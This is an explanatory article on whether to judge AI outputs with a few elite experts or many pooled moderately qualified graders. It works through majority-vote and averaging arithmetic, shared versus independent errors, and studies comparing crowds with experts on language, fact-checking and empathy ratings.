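# Few elite experts or many moderately qualified graders: choosing who judges AI outputs

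## What is being compared when a grading panel is chosen?

AI developers and the researchers who test their systems rely on people to judge much of the output, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a program is safe to run, or which of two replies reads better. Whoever pays for these judgments has to choose between a few highly expert judges and a larger number of less qualified people whose verdicts can be combined.

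Suppose a doctor asks an AI model how to start the epilepsy drug lamotrigine in a patient who already takes valproate, another epilepsy drug. The model gives the standard schedule of 25 milligrams a day for two weeks, then 50 milligrams a day for two more. But valproate slows the body's breakdown of lamotrigine, so this patient should start on half as much, and the standard dose raises the risk of a dangerous rash. The rest of the answer is accurate. An evaluator has $600 to find out whether the answer is sound. At invented but plausible prices, that pays for either three epilepsy neurologists at $200 each or twelve people with some medical training, such as general nurses and biology graduates, at $50 each. The better choice depends on how often each person is wrong and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

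### The terms

All fifteen people are *graders*. A grader is any person or AI model that gives a verdict or score on an output, so a second AI model that checked the schedule would also be one. The neurologists are *specialists* because they work in the answer's exact field. The nurses and graduates are *moderately qualified graders*, who have relevant training but don't specialize in epilepsy. An *elite expert* is one of the few most accurate judges available for a task, whom the evaluator identifies by field or by tested record. A neurologist who had caught nearly every planted dosing error in an earlier trial would qualify. Specialists can be careless graders, so not every specialist is an elite expert.

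Published work uses the word "expert" more loosely than this. *RAVEL* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI-written text, describes 36 people as writing experts. All had at least a bachelor's degree, seven of them in engineering subjects. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several. Some of its crowdworkers had simply declared themselves experts in English. A claim that experts did better or worse than a crowd therefore means little unless the reader knows who the experts were.

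*Pooling* means combining independent verdicts on the same item by a fixed rule. If eight of the twelve mark the schedule as safe and four as unsafe, a majority vote returns "safe". *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) sets out what different rules require. Taking the most common verdict works for any set of options. A median needs options that run from low to high, and a mean needs a numerical scale, so letter grades have a median but no mean. The mean is also easier to manipulate, because a grader who thinks the others too lenient can lower it by reporting a lower score than he believes is right.

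Pooling judgments can produce a contradiction even when each grader is consistent. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts judge a premise, the step from that premise to a conclusion, and the conclusion itself. Two of the three accept the premise, two accept the step, and two reject the conclusion. A panel that grades a proof line by line could contradict itself in the same way, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether graders vote on each line or on the whole proof.

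Scoring the graders requires a *reference answer* to check their verdicts against, which in the lamotrigine case is "unsafe: halve the starting dose". A reference answer may itself be an expert's opinion, and it may be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) measures models against "ground-truth labels" supplied by human experts, so a model that disagrees with a label is marked wrong even when the expert made a mistake.

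*Accuracy* is how often verdicts match the truth; a nurse who is right about 70 answers in 100 has an accuracy of 70 per cent. *Agreement* is how often graders match one another, right or wrong. Twelve graders who all pass the faulty schedule agree perfectly but are all wrong. *RAVEL* reports agreement. Two graders scored each text, and their scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa discounts matches due to chance and reaches 1 when graders always match. The five graders who agreed most with the others then rechecked the annotations meant for release. This is a reasonable way to get consistent scores, but if the group had a misconception, it would also promote the five people who shared it most fully.

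Graders' mistakes can be independent or shared. An *independent error* is one whose occurrence in one grader doesn't change the chance that another makes it. If a nurse skips the line that mentions valproate because her phone rings, the other eleven graders are no more likely to skip it. Pooling cancels these errors because they seldom occur together on the same item. A *shared error* is one that many graders make on the same item for the same reason, such as when nine of the twelve learned the standard schedule but never learned the exception. Pooling preserves this error, and adding another dozen people with the same training would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

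### Three opponents for the same pool

Someone who reports that a crowd beat the experts may mean that it beat the average expert working alone, the best expert working alone, or a panel of experts that cost as much as the crowd. The same crowd can beat one of these and lose to another.

In an invented example, the three neurologists are right about 80, 85 and 90 answers in every 100, and each of the twelve moderately qualified graders is right about 70. The example assumes for now that all errors are independent and that a coin toss settles any tie among the twelve. The majority of the twelve is then right 92.2 per cent of the time, since a wrong result requires at least half of them to be wrong on the same answer. (Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, generalises this calculation.) But the neurologists can vote too. All three are right on 61.2 per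 cent of answers and exactly two on another 32.9 per cent, so their majority is right 94.1 per cent of the time.

| Opponent of the twelve (92.2% accurate) | Opponent's accuracy | Does the pool win? | Decision the result informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neurologist, picked at random | 85% on average | Yes | Whether a pool can stand in for an ordinary specialist |
| The best neurologist | 90% | Yes | Whether to seek out and rely on one top judge |
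| All three neurologists, by majority | 94.1% | No | How to spend $600 |

Comparing the pool with a single neurologist favors the pool, because the pool's grading costs $600 and the neurologist's costs $200. The other $400 would pay for two more neurologists, and the three would also benefit from pooling their grades. To decide which kind of grader to hire, an evaluator therefore needs to compare panels of equal cost.

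The result of that comparison depends on price as much as on skill. If each neurologist had charged $300, the money for three would have hired eighteen of the cheaper graders, whose majority would be right 96.0 per cent of the time, and the pool would have won all three comparisons. The result also depends on the assumption that graders make their errors independently. If ten answers in every hundred contained a mistake that none of the moderately qualified graders could recognise, adding more of them could not raise the pool's accuracy above 90 per cent.

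Graders' prices vary enough to affect the comparison. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking the reliability of AI models that act as graders, puts labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. The gap between two groups of graders was far smaller in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, where crowdworkers cost a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples and local students $68.75. The nominal price didn't account for the 23 of 41 crowdworkers whom the researchers had to disregard, though crowdworkers still cost less per correct answer. At that rate of loss, an evaluator who pays for twelve graders ends up with about five, so a fair comparison at equal cost has to count usable verdicts.

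Research on crowds has tended to use the easier opponents. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if

$$E[(C-Y)^2] \le E[(P-Y)^2],$$

where $Y$ is the true value, $C$ is a weighted average of the members' estimates, $P$ is the estimate of one member drawn at random, and $E$ stands for the expected value. In words, the crowd's squared error must be no larger, on average, than that of the member drawn. Earlier definitions, they note, mostly compared the crowd with its average member. Theirs is more general, because the draw may favour members with a good record; fix the draw so that it always lands on the best member, and the formula covers that contest as well. Meslec and Curseu, in *Too close or too far hurts*, have names for the two standards: "weak" synergy when a group outperforms its average member, "strong" synergy when it outperforms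 its best.

All of these definitions compare the crowd with one of its own members. A pool of nurses can therefore be wise in Davis-Stober and colleagues' sense, and even show strong synergy, but still do worse than every neurologist outside the pool.

Another problem with comparing a panel to the best single expert is that the evaluator has to hire that expert before the grading starts, but can only see who was most accurate afterwards. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll of Duke University says that somebody in a crowd may well have guessed right, but it is difficult to know in advance who it will be.

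### Galton's ox

The best-known early demonstration of pooled judgment comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton reported that the middle one of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Single guesses were much more scattered, with a "probable error" (the distance from the middle guess that half of them exceed) of 37 pounds.

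A century later, Wallis (2014) went through Galton's papers for *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found mistakes in the printed figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, and the median guess was 1,208, 11 pounds too high. The mean guess, which Galton gave only in a later letter, was exactly 1,197. Averaging works in such a case because independent errors tend to fall on both sides of the truth, according to the review chapter *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*.

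The pool easily beat a typical entrant but not the best one, since Galton's worksheets show a single winner who had guessed 1,197 pounds. Nobody compared the pool with a panel of experts, because nobody knew who the experts were. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers, farmers or others who handle cattle for a living, and that Galton had therefore measured the judgment of experts rather than the public. Galton answered that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested adding a line for "Occupation" to future cards. The ox contest therefore supports pooling but gives almost no guidance on whether to pool laypeople or professionals.

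### Facts and preferences

Dietrich and List hold that we can ask whether a group's judgment can "track the truth", as well as reflect what its members think, only if there is a fact that does not depend on the judges. The ox's weight was such a fact. Whether a proof is valid is another, and so is whether the lamotrigine schedule is safe, because the schedule would put the patient at risk even if every grader passed it.

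Other questions are about what a population thinks. If a developer wants to know which of two replies users prefer, laypeople may be the right judges by definition, since their preferences are what is being measured. A neurologist can report her own preference or try to predict other people's, but her training doesn't make her an authority on what users prefer. Shared error also means something different here, because when most users like the same reply for the same reason, their preference is the finding, even if the reason is poor.

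When the question is which reply users prefer, the graders have to resemble the users, so twelve nurses may be no better than three neurologists if the users are patients. There also have to be enough graders. If 60 per cent of users prefer one reply, a panel of twelve randomly chosen users will still favour the other about one time in four, with ties settled by a coin toss. Adding a few hundred more users would reduce this error, but giving the twelve more training would not.

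Practical advice tends to follow the same line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns simple preference and fluency to crowds and technical accuracy and safety to experts, and calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluations such as checking medical advice. It recommends crowds largely because they are often the only practical source of preferences at large scale. The definitional argument is stronger where it applies, because it would hold even if specialists cost nothing. For questions of fact, the guide's division is only a rule of thumb, and evidence about accuracy could justify a different choice for a particular task.

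Many grading forms don't separate the two targets because they ask only which reply is better. Patients shown the faulty lamotrigine schedule beside a correct one that spends a paragraph on valproate might well prefer the faulty one because it is shorter and easier to follow. Their votes could be an accurate record of what patients like, but an evaluator would be wrong to treat them as a judgment of the dose, because the patients were judging which reply they preferred.

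## How does pooling cancel error, and how many graders equal one expert?

When a question has a factual answer, an evaluator can use the number of graders and their accuracy to calculate how much pooling helps. The calculations below are for graders who err independently.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an odd number of graders vote on it independently, and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half but short of certainty. A majority of three or more is then right more often than any one grader. Adding two more graders always raises its accuracy, which approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. For $n$ graders who are each right with probability $p$, Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives the probability that the majority is right as

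$$P(n,p)=\sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{h}\,p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of graders who vote correctly. The product $p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}$ is the chance that one particular set of $h$ graders is right while the rest are wrong, and the binomial coefficient in front is the number of such sets. With five graders who are each right 70 per cent of the time, all five are right on 16.8 per cent of items, exactly four on 36.0 per cent and exactly three on 30.9 per cent. Their majority is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time.

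Grossi's proof also shows why extra graders help. Two newcomers can change the verdict only if the existing panel is split by a single vote and both side with the minority. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. These outcomes occur in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, where $p$ is each grader's chance of being right, so newcomers who are right 70 per cent of the time correct seven verdicts for every three they overturn wrongly. One-vote splits become rarer as the panel grows, so the gains shrink. Adding two of these graders raises the accuracy of a panel of three by 5.3 percentage points, but that of a panel of thirteen by only 1.2.

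| Graders on the panel | Majority accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 70% | If each is right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 97.3% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| 13 | 77.1% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
| 27 | 85.5% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

If an expert is right 85 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five graders who are each right 70 per cent of the time is slightly less accurate than she is, and a vote of seven is more accurate. Three such experts voting together are right 93.9 per cent of the time. Thirteen of the weaker graders fall just short of that, and fifteen exceed it. It takes twenty-one to match five experts.

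The number of weaker graders needed to replace each expert therefore falls from seven to five and then to just over four. Experts are better value at all three sizes if each costs four times as much as a weaker grader, as the neurologists in the lamotrigine example did, but the pool is better value at all three if each expert costs seven times as much. Between those prices, the better choice depends on how many experts the budget would buy.

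Panels with an even number of graders waste a little money. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that if a fair coin settles ties, an even panel is exactly as accurate as a panel with one fewer grader. The twelfth nurse or graduate in the lamotrigine example would cost $50 and add nothing to accuracy.

Matching an expert takes many more graders when each one is less accurate. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, it takes twenty-seven to beat one expert and fifty-nine to beat three, about four times as many as at 70 per cent. The number needed depends on each grader's edge over a coin toss, which is 10 points at 60 per cent accuracy, half the 20 points at 70 per cent.

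Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, calculate how large an expert's edge, meaning her accuracy above 50 per cent, must be to beat a panel of graders who are barely better than chance. She needs 1.5 times their individual edge to beat three of them, 2.2 times to beat seven and 3.1 times to beat fifteen. For a large panel of $n$ graders the multiple is roughly $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so a panel has to be four times as large to match an expert with twice the edge. This rule overestimates panels whose members are well above chance. For example, an expert who is right 85 per cent of the time has 1.75 times the edge of a grader who is right 70 per cent of the time. The rule implies that five such graders would beat her, but it takes seven.

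A larger panel may also leave each grader with less time. In Arrhenius and Markström's model, graders start at 50 per cent accuracy and improve in proportion to the time they spend. If one grader would reach 80 per cent after six hours, three graders with two hours each would reach only 60 per cent, and their majority vote 64.8 per cent. In this model, three graders can overtake one only if they learn more than twice as fast as the single grader, and seven only if they learn more than three times as fast.

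The result reverses once extra time stops helping. If nobody can get past two-thirds accuracy, a majority vote of three graders who have all reached that limit is right 74 per cent of the time. Arrhenius and Markström concede that steady improvement to perfect accuracy is unrealistic. Still, the model gives a reasonable order for spending, first on more time for each grader while accuracy is still rising, then on more graders.

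### Numerical scores

Many evaluations ask for a number instead of a verdict. An evaluator might ask graders to estimate what percentage of the citations in an AI-written report support the claims attached to them. The usual measure of how much such estimates scatter is the variance, the average squared distance from their mean. For a sum of $n$ estimates $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i X_i\Big)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

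Arrhenius and Markström use this formula for votes, but it applies equally to scores. The covariance terms measure how far pairs of graders err in the same direction, and they are zero when graders err independently. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum then has variance $n\sigma^2$. Taking the mean means dividing the sum by $n$, which divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

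The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four graders halve the error of a single grader, and halving it again takes sixteen in total.

Galton's ox gives a rough check. Single guesses had a probable error of 37 pounds. If the 787 guesses were independent, the probable error of their mean should have been 37 divided by the square root of 787, or about 1.3 pounds. The actual mean matched the ox's weight to the pound.

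The same rule gives the number of graders equal to one expert. If the expert's estimates have variance $\sigma_E^2$ and a weaker grader's have variance $\sigma_G^2$, the mean of $n$ weaker graders matches the expert when

$$n=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_E^2}.$$

Suppose an expert's estimates of the citation figure typically miss by 4 percentage points and a weaker grader's by 12. The ratio of the variances is 144 to 16, so the average of nine weaker graders is as accurate as one expert. The ratio is the same for larger panels, so 27 weaker graders match three experts. The evaluator should therefore hire the weaker graders if an expert costs more than nine times as much as one of them.

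This assumes that neither group is biased. In lecture slides on the sizes of crowds and committees, Galesic (2017) lists bias separately from variance in the error of a group's average, and adding independent graders shrinks only the variance. If the weaker graders' estimates are 3 points too high on average, the expected squared error of their mean is $9+144/n$. Matching an unbiased expert with an expected squared error of 16 then takes twenty-one graders instead of nine. If the bias is 5 points, the expected squared error stays above 25, so no number of graders would be enough.

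### When more votes make the panel worse

Condorcet's result reverses when each grader is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, graders added to the panel correct four wrong verdicts for every six right ones they overturn. The majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time with three such graders, 29.0 per cent with seven and 14.5 per cent with twenty-seven.

A grader who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can guess and be right 50 per cent of the time on average. He will do worse than that only if something misleads him. In the lamotrigine example, a nurse who had learned only the standard schedule would probably do worse than a classmate who had never heard of the drug.

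With more than two options, a grader can be right less than half the time and still be worth pooling. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large vote fails when some wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 40 per cent of graders choose the right answer and 20 per cent choose each of three wrong ones, a large enough panel will pick the right answer.

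Vilone (2022), in *Noise and Fluctuations Can Undermine the Efficiency of Majority Rule*, simulated groups sorting items into five categories, modelled on grading damage in disaster photographs. Each simulated volunteer was right half the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other four categories. On those settings, five volunteers who adopt the most common label are right about 71 per cent of the time. Simulated inexperienced graders were right 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among five categories, and pooling did not make them more accurate.

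### Easy and hard items in one batch

An average accuracy above 50 per cent doesn't guarantee that graders are above 50 per cent on every item. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of a judge who is right about most cases but wrong about most of those in which a lying witness seems honest. Adding more judges like this would make the verdicts in those cases worse, which is one reason the entry rejects the idea that a huge panel becomes infallible.

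Liu gives the extreme case. Suppose each grader in one pool has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every item. In a second pool, every grader is right on the same 70 per cent of items and wrong on the rest. A single grader from either pool averages 70 per cent. Combining more graders' answers moves the first pool towards perfect accuracy but leaves the second at 70 per cent, because its members never disagree.

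Real batches probably fall between these cases. In a batch of 100 AI answers, 80 might be easy and 20 hard. Each grader might have an 80 per cent chance of judging an easy answer correctly but only a 30 per cent chance on a hard one, perhaps because the hard answers contain plausible mistakes. Each grader's average accuracy would again be 70 per cent.

| Graders on the panel | Easy answers judged correctly, of 80 | Hard answers judged correctly, of 20 | Total, of 100 | Total if all 100 were equally difficult |
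|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 4.3 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| 7 | 77.3 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 87.4 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 1.2 | 80.7 | 93.8 |
| 27 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 80.3 | 98.6 |
| Unlimited | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences between the parts and the totals.)

Pooling improves the easy judgments and worsens the hard ones from the start. The total rises at first because the easy answers are more numerous, but the panel soon has almost all of them right and has little left to gain. It is still losing hard ones, so the total peaks at thirteen graders. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best panel size in a batch of this kind. If a share $\alpha$ of the items is easy, and a grader is right with probability $p_1$ on easy items and $p_2$ on hard ones, the best size is roughly

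$$K^*=\frac{2\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)},$$

which comes to 13.2 for these numbers.

Seven graders at 70 per cent were enough to beat one expert at 85 per cent when all items were alike, but in the mixed batch no number of them is enough. The experts can also gain from pooling if they are right more than half the time on both easy and hard items. An expert who is right on 90 per cent of the easy items and 65 per cent of the hard ones averages 85 per cent, and three such experts reach 92.1 per cent by majority vote. An evaluator who knows only that one group averages 70 per cent and the other 85 cannot tell whether the weaker group could ever match the stronger one.

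Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer to each. On high-school physics questions, accuracy first rose with the number of answers collected and then fell. Collecting more answers helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Although these answers all came from one model, the same arithmetic applies to people drawn at random from one pool.

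The best panel can therefore be small. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found through simulation and mathematical analysis that moderate-sized groups often do best when accuracy is averaged over a realistic range of difficulty. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, says the best size is probably around five to seven people for qualitative decisions such as choosing a diagnosis.

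The five-to-seven range depends on the mix of easy and hard items. If 60 answers were easy and 40 hard, and each grader was right 80 per cent of the time on the easy ones and 40 per cent on the hard ones, the best panel would have seven members, who would judge 69.6 answers correctly on average. One grader would get 64 right, and a very large panel only 60. But the best panel for the 80-to-20 batch has thirteen members, so five to seven is only a sensible starting guess.

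An evaluator with reference answers for a trial batch can test whether a third grader would help. Liu's method needs two independent verdicts on each item. If the two graders disagree on more than twice as many items as they both get wrong, a majority of three must be more accurate than one grader, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. In the 80-to-20 example, two graders would disagree on 34 answers and both be wrong on 13, which passes the test.

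Those two counts also put the accuracy of three graders between 72.3 and 78.7 per cent (the true figure is 76.0). For an unlimited panel, however, they are compatible with any accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. So a trial with two verdicts per item can justify hiring a third grader, but it gives very little guidance on whether to hire as many as thirty.

Ranking graders by their individual scores can mislead for the same reason. On two public sets of yes-or-no language tasks, Liu found a case where the model that was less accurate on a single call became the more accurate one after voting.

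### The assumptions behind the numbers

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call it the only truly restrictive one in the standard model of expert voting. Keeping graders apart doesn't make them independent if they have had the same training.

Every calculation so far has also given each grader an equal vote. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting with equal votes makes the fewest errors when graders are independent and equally accurate and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The last condition often fails in AI evaluation, where faults may be rare. If 5 answers in 100 are faulty and two of three graders, each right 70 per cent of the time, flag an answer, the chance that it is faulty is only 11 per cent. The evaluator may want to act on the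 flag anyway, since missing a dangerous answer can be far worse than rechecking a sound one.

Equal votes cause more trouble when skill is unequal. If two graders who are each right 60 per cent of the time join an expert who is right 85 per cent of the time, the majority is right 76.8 per cent of the time, so the evaluator has paid extra to do worse than the expert alone. With two graders at 70 per cent, the majority is right 84.7 per cent of the time, still slightly less than the expert alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in electorates that add much less competent voters. Giving more accurate graders heavier votes can prevent the loss if the evaluator knows which graders those are.

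Unequal skill does no harm if the average stays the same. By majority vote, the three neurologists with accuracies of 80, 85 and 90 per cent were right 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.9 per cent for three with accuracies of 85 per cent each. Arrhenius and Markström cite a proof that, for panels of the same size and average accuracy, equal skill gives the lowest chance of a correct majority. They warn against reading this as an argument for diversity, because the gain comes from the stronger members, who more than make up for the weaker ones.

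## When have several non-expert labels matched an expert's?

Graders' errors are rarely independent, so an evaluator can't calculate how many non-experts equal one expert from accuracy figures alone. The number has to be measured on real items. Computer scientists began doing this once online marketplaces made non-experts cheap to hire.

### Five language tasks

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) chose five language tasks that already had reference answers, mostly from experts. They bought ten independent labels for each item on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

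In the most detailed of the five experiments, workers read 100 news headlines, such as "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'", and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions and from −100 to 100 for overall tone. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. To see how good a single expert was, Snow and colleagues correlated each expert's scores with the average of the other five. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they show no such pattern.) They then averaged the scores of two workers, three workers and so on up to ten, and correlated each of those averages with the average of five experts' scores.

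On average, four workers matched one expert, but the number varied widely between emotions.

| Scale | One expert's correlation with five experts | One worker's | Ten workers', averaged | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Overall tone | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
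| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

A single worker judged anger almost as well as an expert, so two workers were enough to match one. Surprise took nine workers because a single worker's scores were so weakly related to the experts' scores, even though the experts also agreed poorly with each other. On fear, ten workers came close to matching an expert but did not.

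A few more workers would probably have been enough for fear too. If one worker's scores correlate with the experts' at $r_1$, and any two workers' scores correlate with each other at $\rho$, the average of $k$ workers should correlate with the experts at

$$r_k=r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

When $\rho$ is set to fit the results for one worker and for ten, this formula comes within 0.03 of the published correlation at the number of workers that matched one expert on each of the six scales other than fear. For fear, it implies that about fifteen workers would have matched one expert.

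The workers also did well on the other four tasks. When they scored 30 pairs of words for similarity of meaning, their average scores had a correlation of 0.952 with those from an older study, compared with 0.958 for an earlier repeat of that study. When they judged which of two events in a text came first, their majority vote matched the reference answer 94 per cent of the time, though there was no expert figure for that exact task.

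In the textual entailment task, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the reference answer for 89.7 per cent of pairs. This was close to, but below, the rate at which experts had agreed with one another, which was 91 per cent in one part of the collection and 96 per cent in another.

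The last task was to say whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country in each of 177 passages. The workers' majority answer differed from the reference only once, on a sentence that began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The reference answer was "head of a company", which nine of the ten workers had rejected. Snow and colleagues found that the majority was right and corrected the reference.

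Until then, that correct vote had counted as the workers' only mistake. All five experiments measured agreement with existing labels, not accuracy. The headline experiment compared workers with the experts' average, so it could not have shown that any pool of workers was better than the experts as a group, and a misconception shared by workers and experts would have counted as a success. The correlations would also have been the same if every worker had scored every headline 20 points too high for anger, because a constant difference between two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation.

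Snow and colleagues also used the headline scores to train a simple program that predicts emotion. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when it learned from one worker's score per headline than from one expert's. They suggest that this is because each person has their own bias, and the workers' scores came from several people, so no single bias affected the whole set. If that is right, an evaluator who can collect only one verdict per item may still benefit from dividing the items among several graders.

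All five tasks used short items, from a pair of words to a paragraph, and workers either picked from a few fixed answers or gave a number within a set range. The tasks required only knowledge that every fluent reader has. Grading a translation requires a second language and diagnosing a patient requires clinical training, so the average of four workers per expert may not hold for either.

### News stories

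In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether news stories were accurate, which fluent readers can't always tell. They used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its main claim. Each of 1,128 American laypeople rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain.

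The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. Allen and colleagues then drew simulated crowds, half Democrats and half Republicans, and correlated each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. When laypeople saw the publisher, crowds of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly different from 0.62, and crowds of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. When they did not see the publisher, it took crowds of twelve to reach 0.57. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

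However, this comparison overstates how well the crowd did. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the 0.66 is between the crowd and the average of three fact-checkers. An average is easier to match because some of the individual quirks cancel out. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. So the crowd of 22 probably did almost as well as one professional, which is still impressive for people who had read two sentences and looked nothing up.

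The crowd did best on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. Given one article that the fact-checkers had mostly called true and another that they hadn't, 26 laypeople who saw the publisher rated the true one higher 86 per cent of the time. The figure was at least 90 per cent for the articles on which all three fact-checkers had agreed, about half the total, and between 74 and 78 per cent for those on which they had disagreed.

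Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, however, found that crowds did not reach the level of professional fact-checkers. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, give the figures. One fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8 per cent of the time. A crowd's most common verdict matched the fact-checkers' less than 63 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent when the crowd included only people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning method for combining the crowd's ratings reached 68 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for a fact-checker on the same articles.

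Sanderson and Tucker, who both worked on the second study, point to three differences that might explain the gap. Their stories all came from outlets known for publishing false ones, whereas Facebook's set included mainstream news. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so the truth about them was well established. And their laypeople received the full article rather than the headline. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The age of the stories would be the most worrying explanation for anyone who grades AI outputs, because a new answer, like a new story, hasn't yet been checked in public.

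### Empathy, political texts and fiction

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowds with experts on questions where even careful graders can differ. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three AI models rated the same 200 text conversations, in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. They used four questionnaires with 21 questions in total, such as how far the helper dismissed the other person's feelings.

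Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Across the 21 questions, the median agreement between two experts was 0.58. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the middle expert rating at 0.60, but the crowd did so at only 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its full results support 0.33.)

The crowd agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was on topic, easy to understand and warm. The crowd agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with one another on how much practical advice the helper gave (0.34, against 0.77 between experts), how far the reply would make the person feel understood (0.20 against 0.60) and how far the helper dismissed the person's feelings (0.12 against 0.49).

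Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48 per cent of the conversations where the experts found the helper dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the helper had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave helpers credit for good intentions or put in less effort, but they can't tell which from their data.

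If the experts were right, this generosity was a shared error. Averaging the crowd's ratings didn't bring them up to expert level, but this was a weak test of pooling because some conversations had only one crowdworker and none had more than eleven. Snow and colleagues needed as many as nine raters on some scales. The choice of measure may also explain part of the contrast with the headline experiment, because uniform generosity lowers kappa but not correlation. An evaluator who only wants to rank replies from best to worst could use graders who are all equally generous.

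The experts may also have been wrong. All three were co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another. Six questions asked graders to predict how a reply would make the person who had described a problem feel. Those people also reported how they felt, and their reports agreed better with the crowd's ratings (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). They are surely better authorities on their own feelings than a professor of communication is. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the people seeking support may simply both have tended to rate generously.

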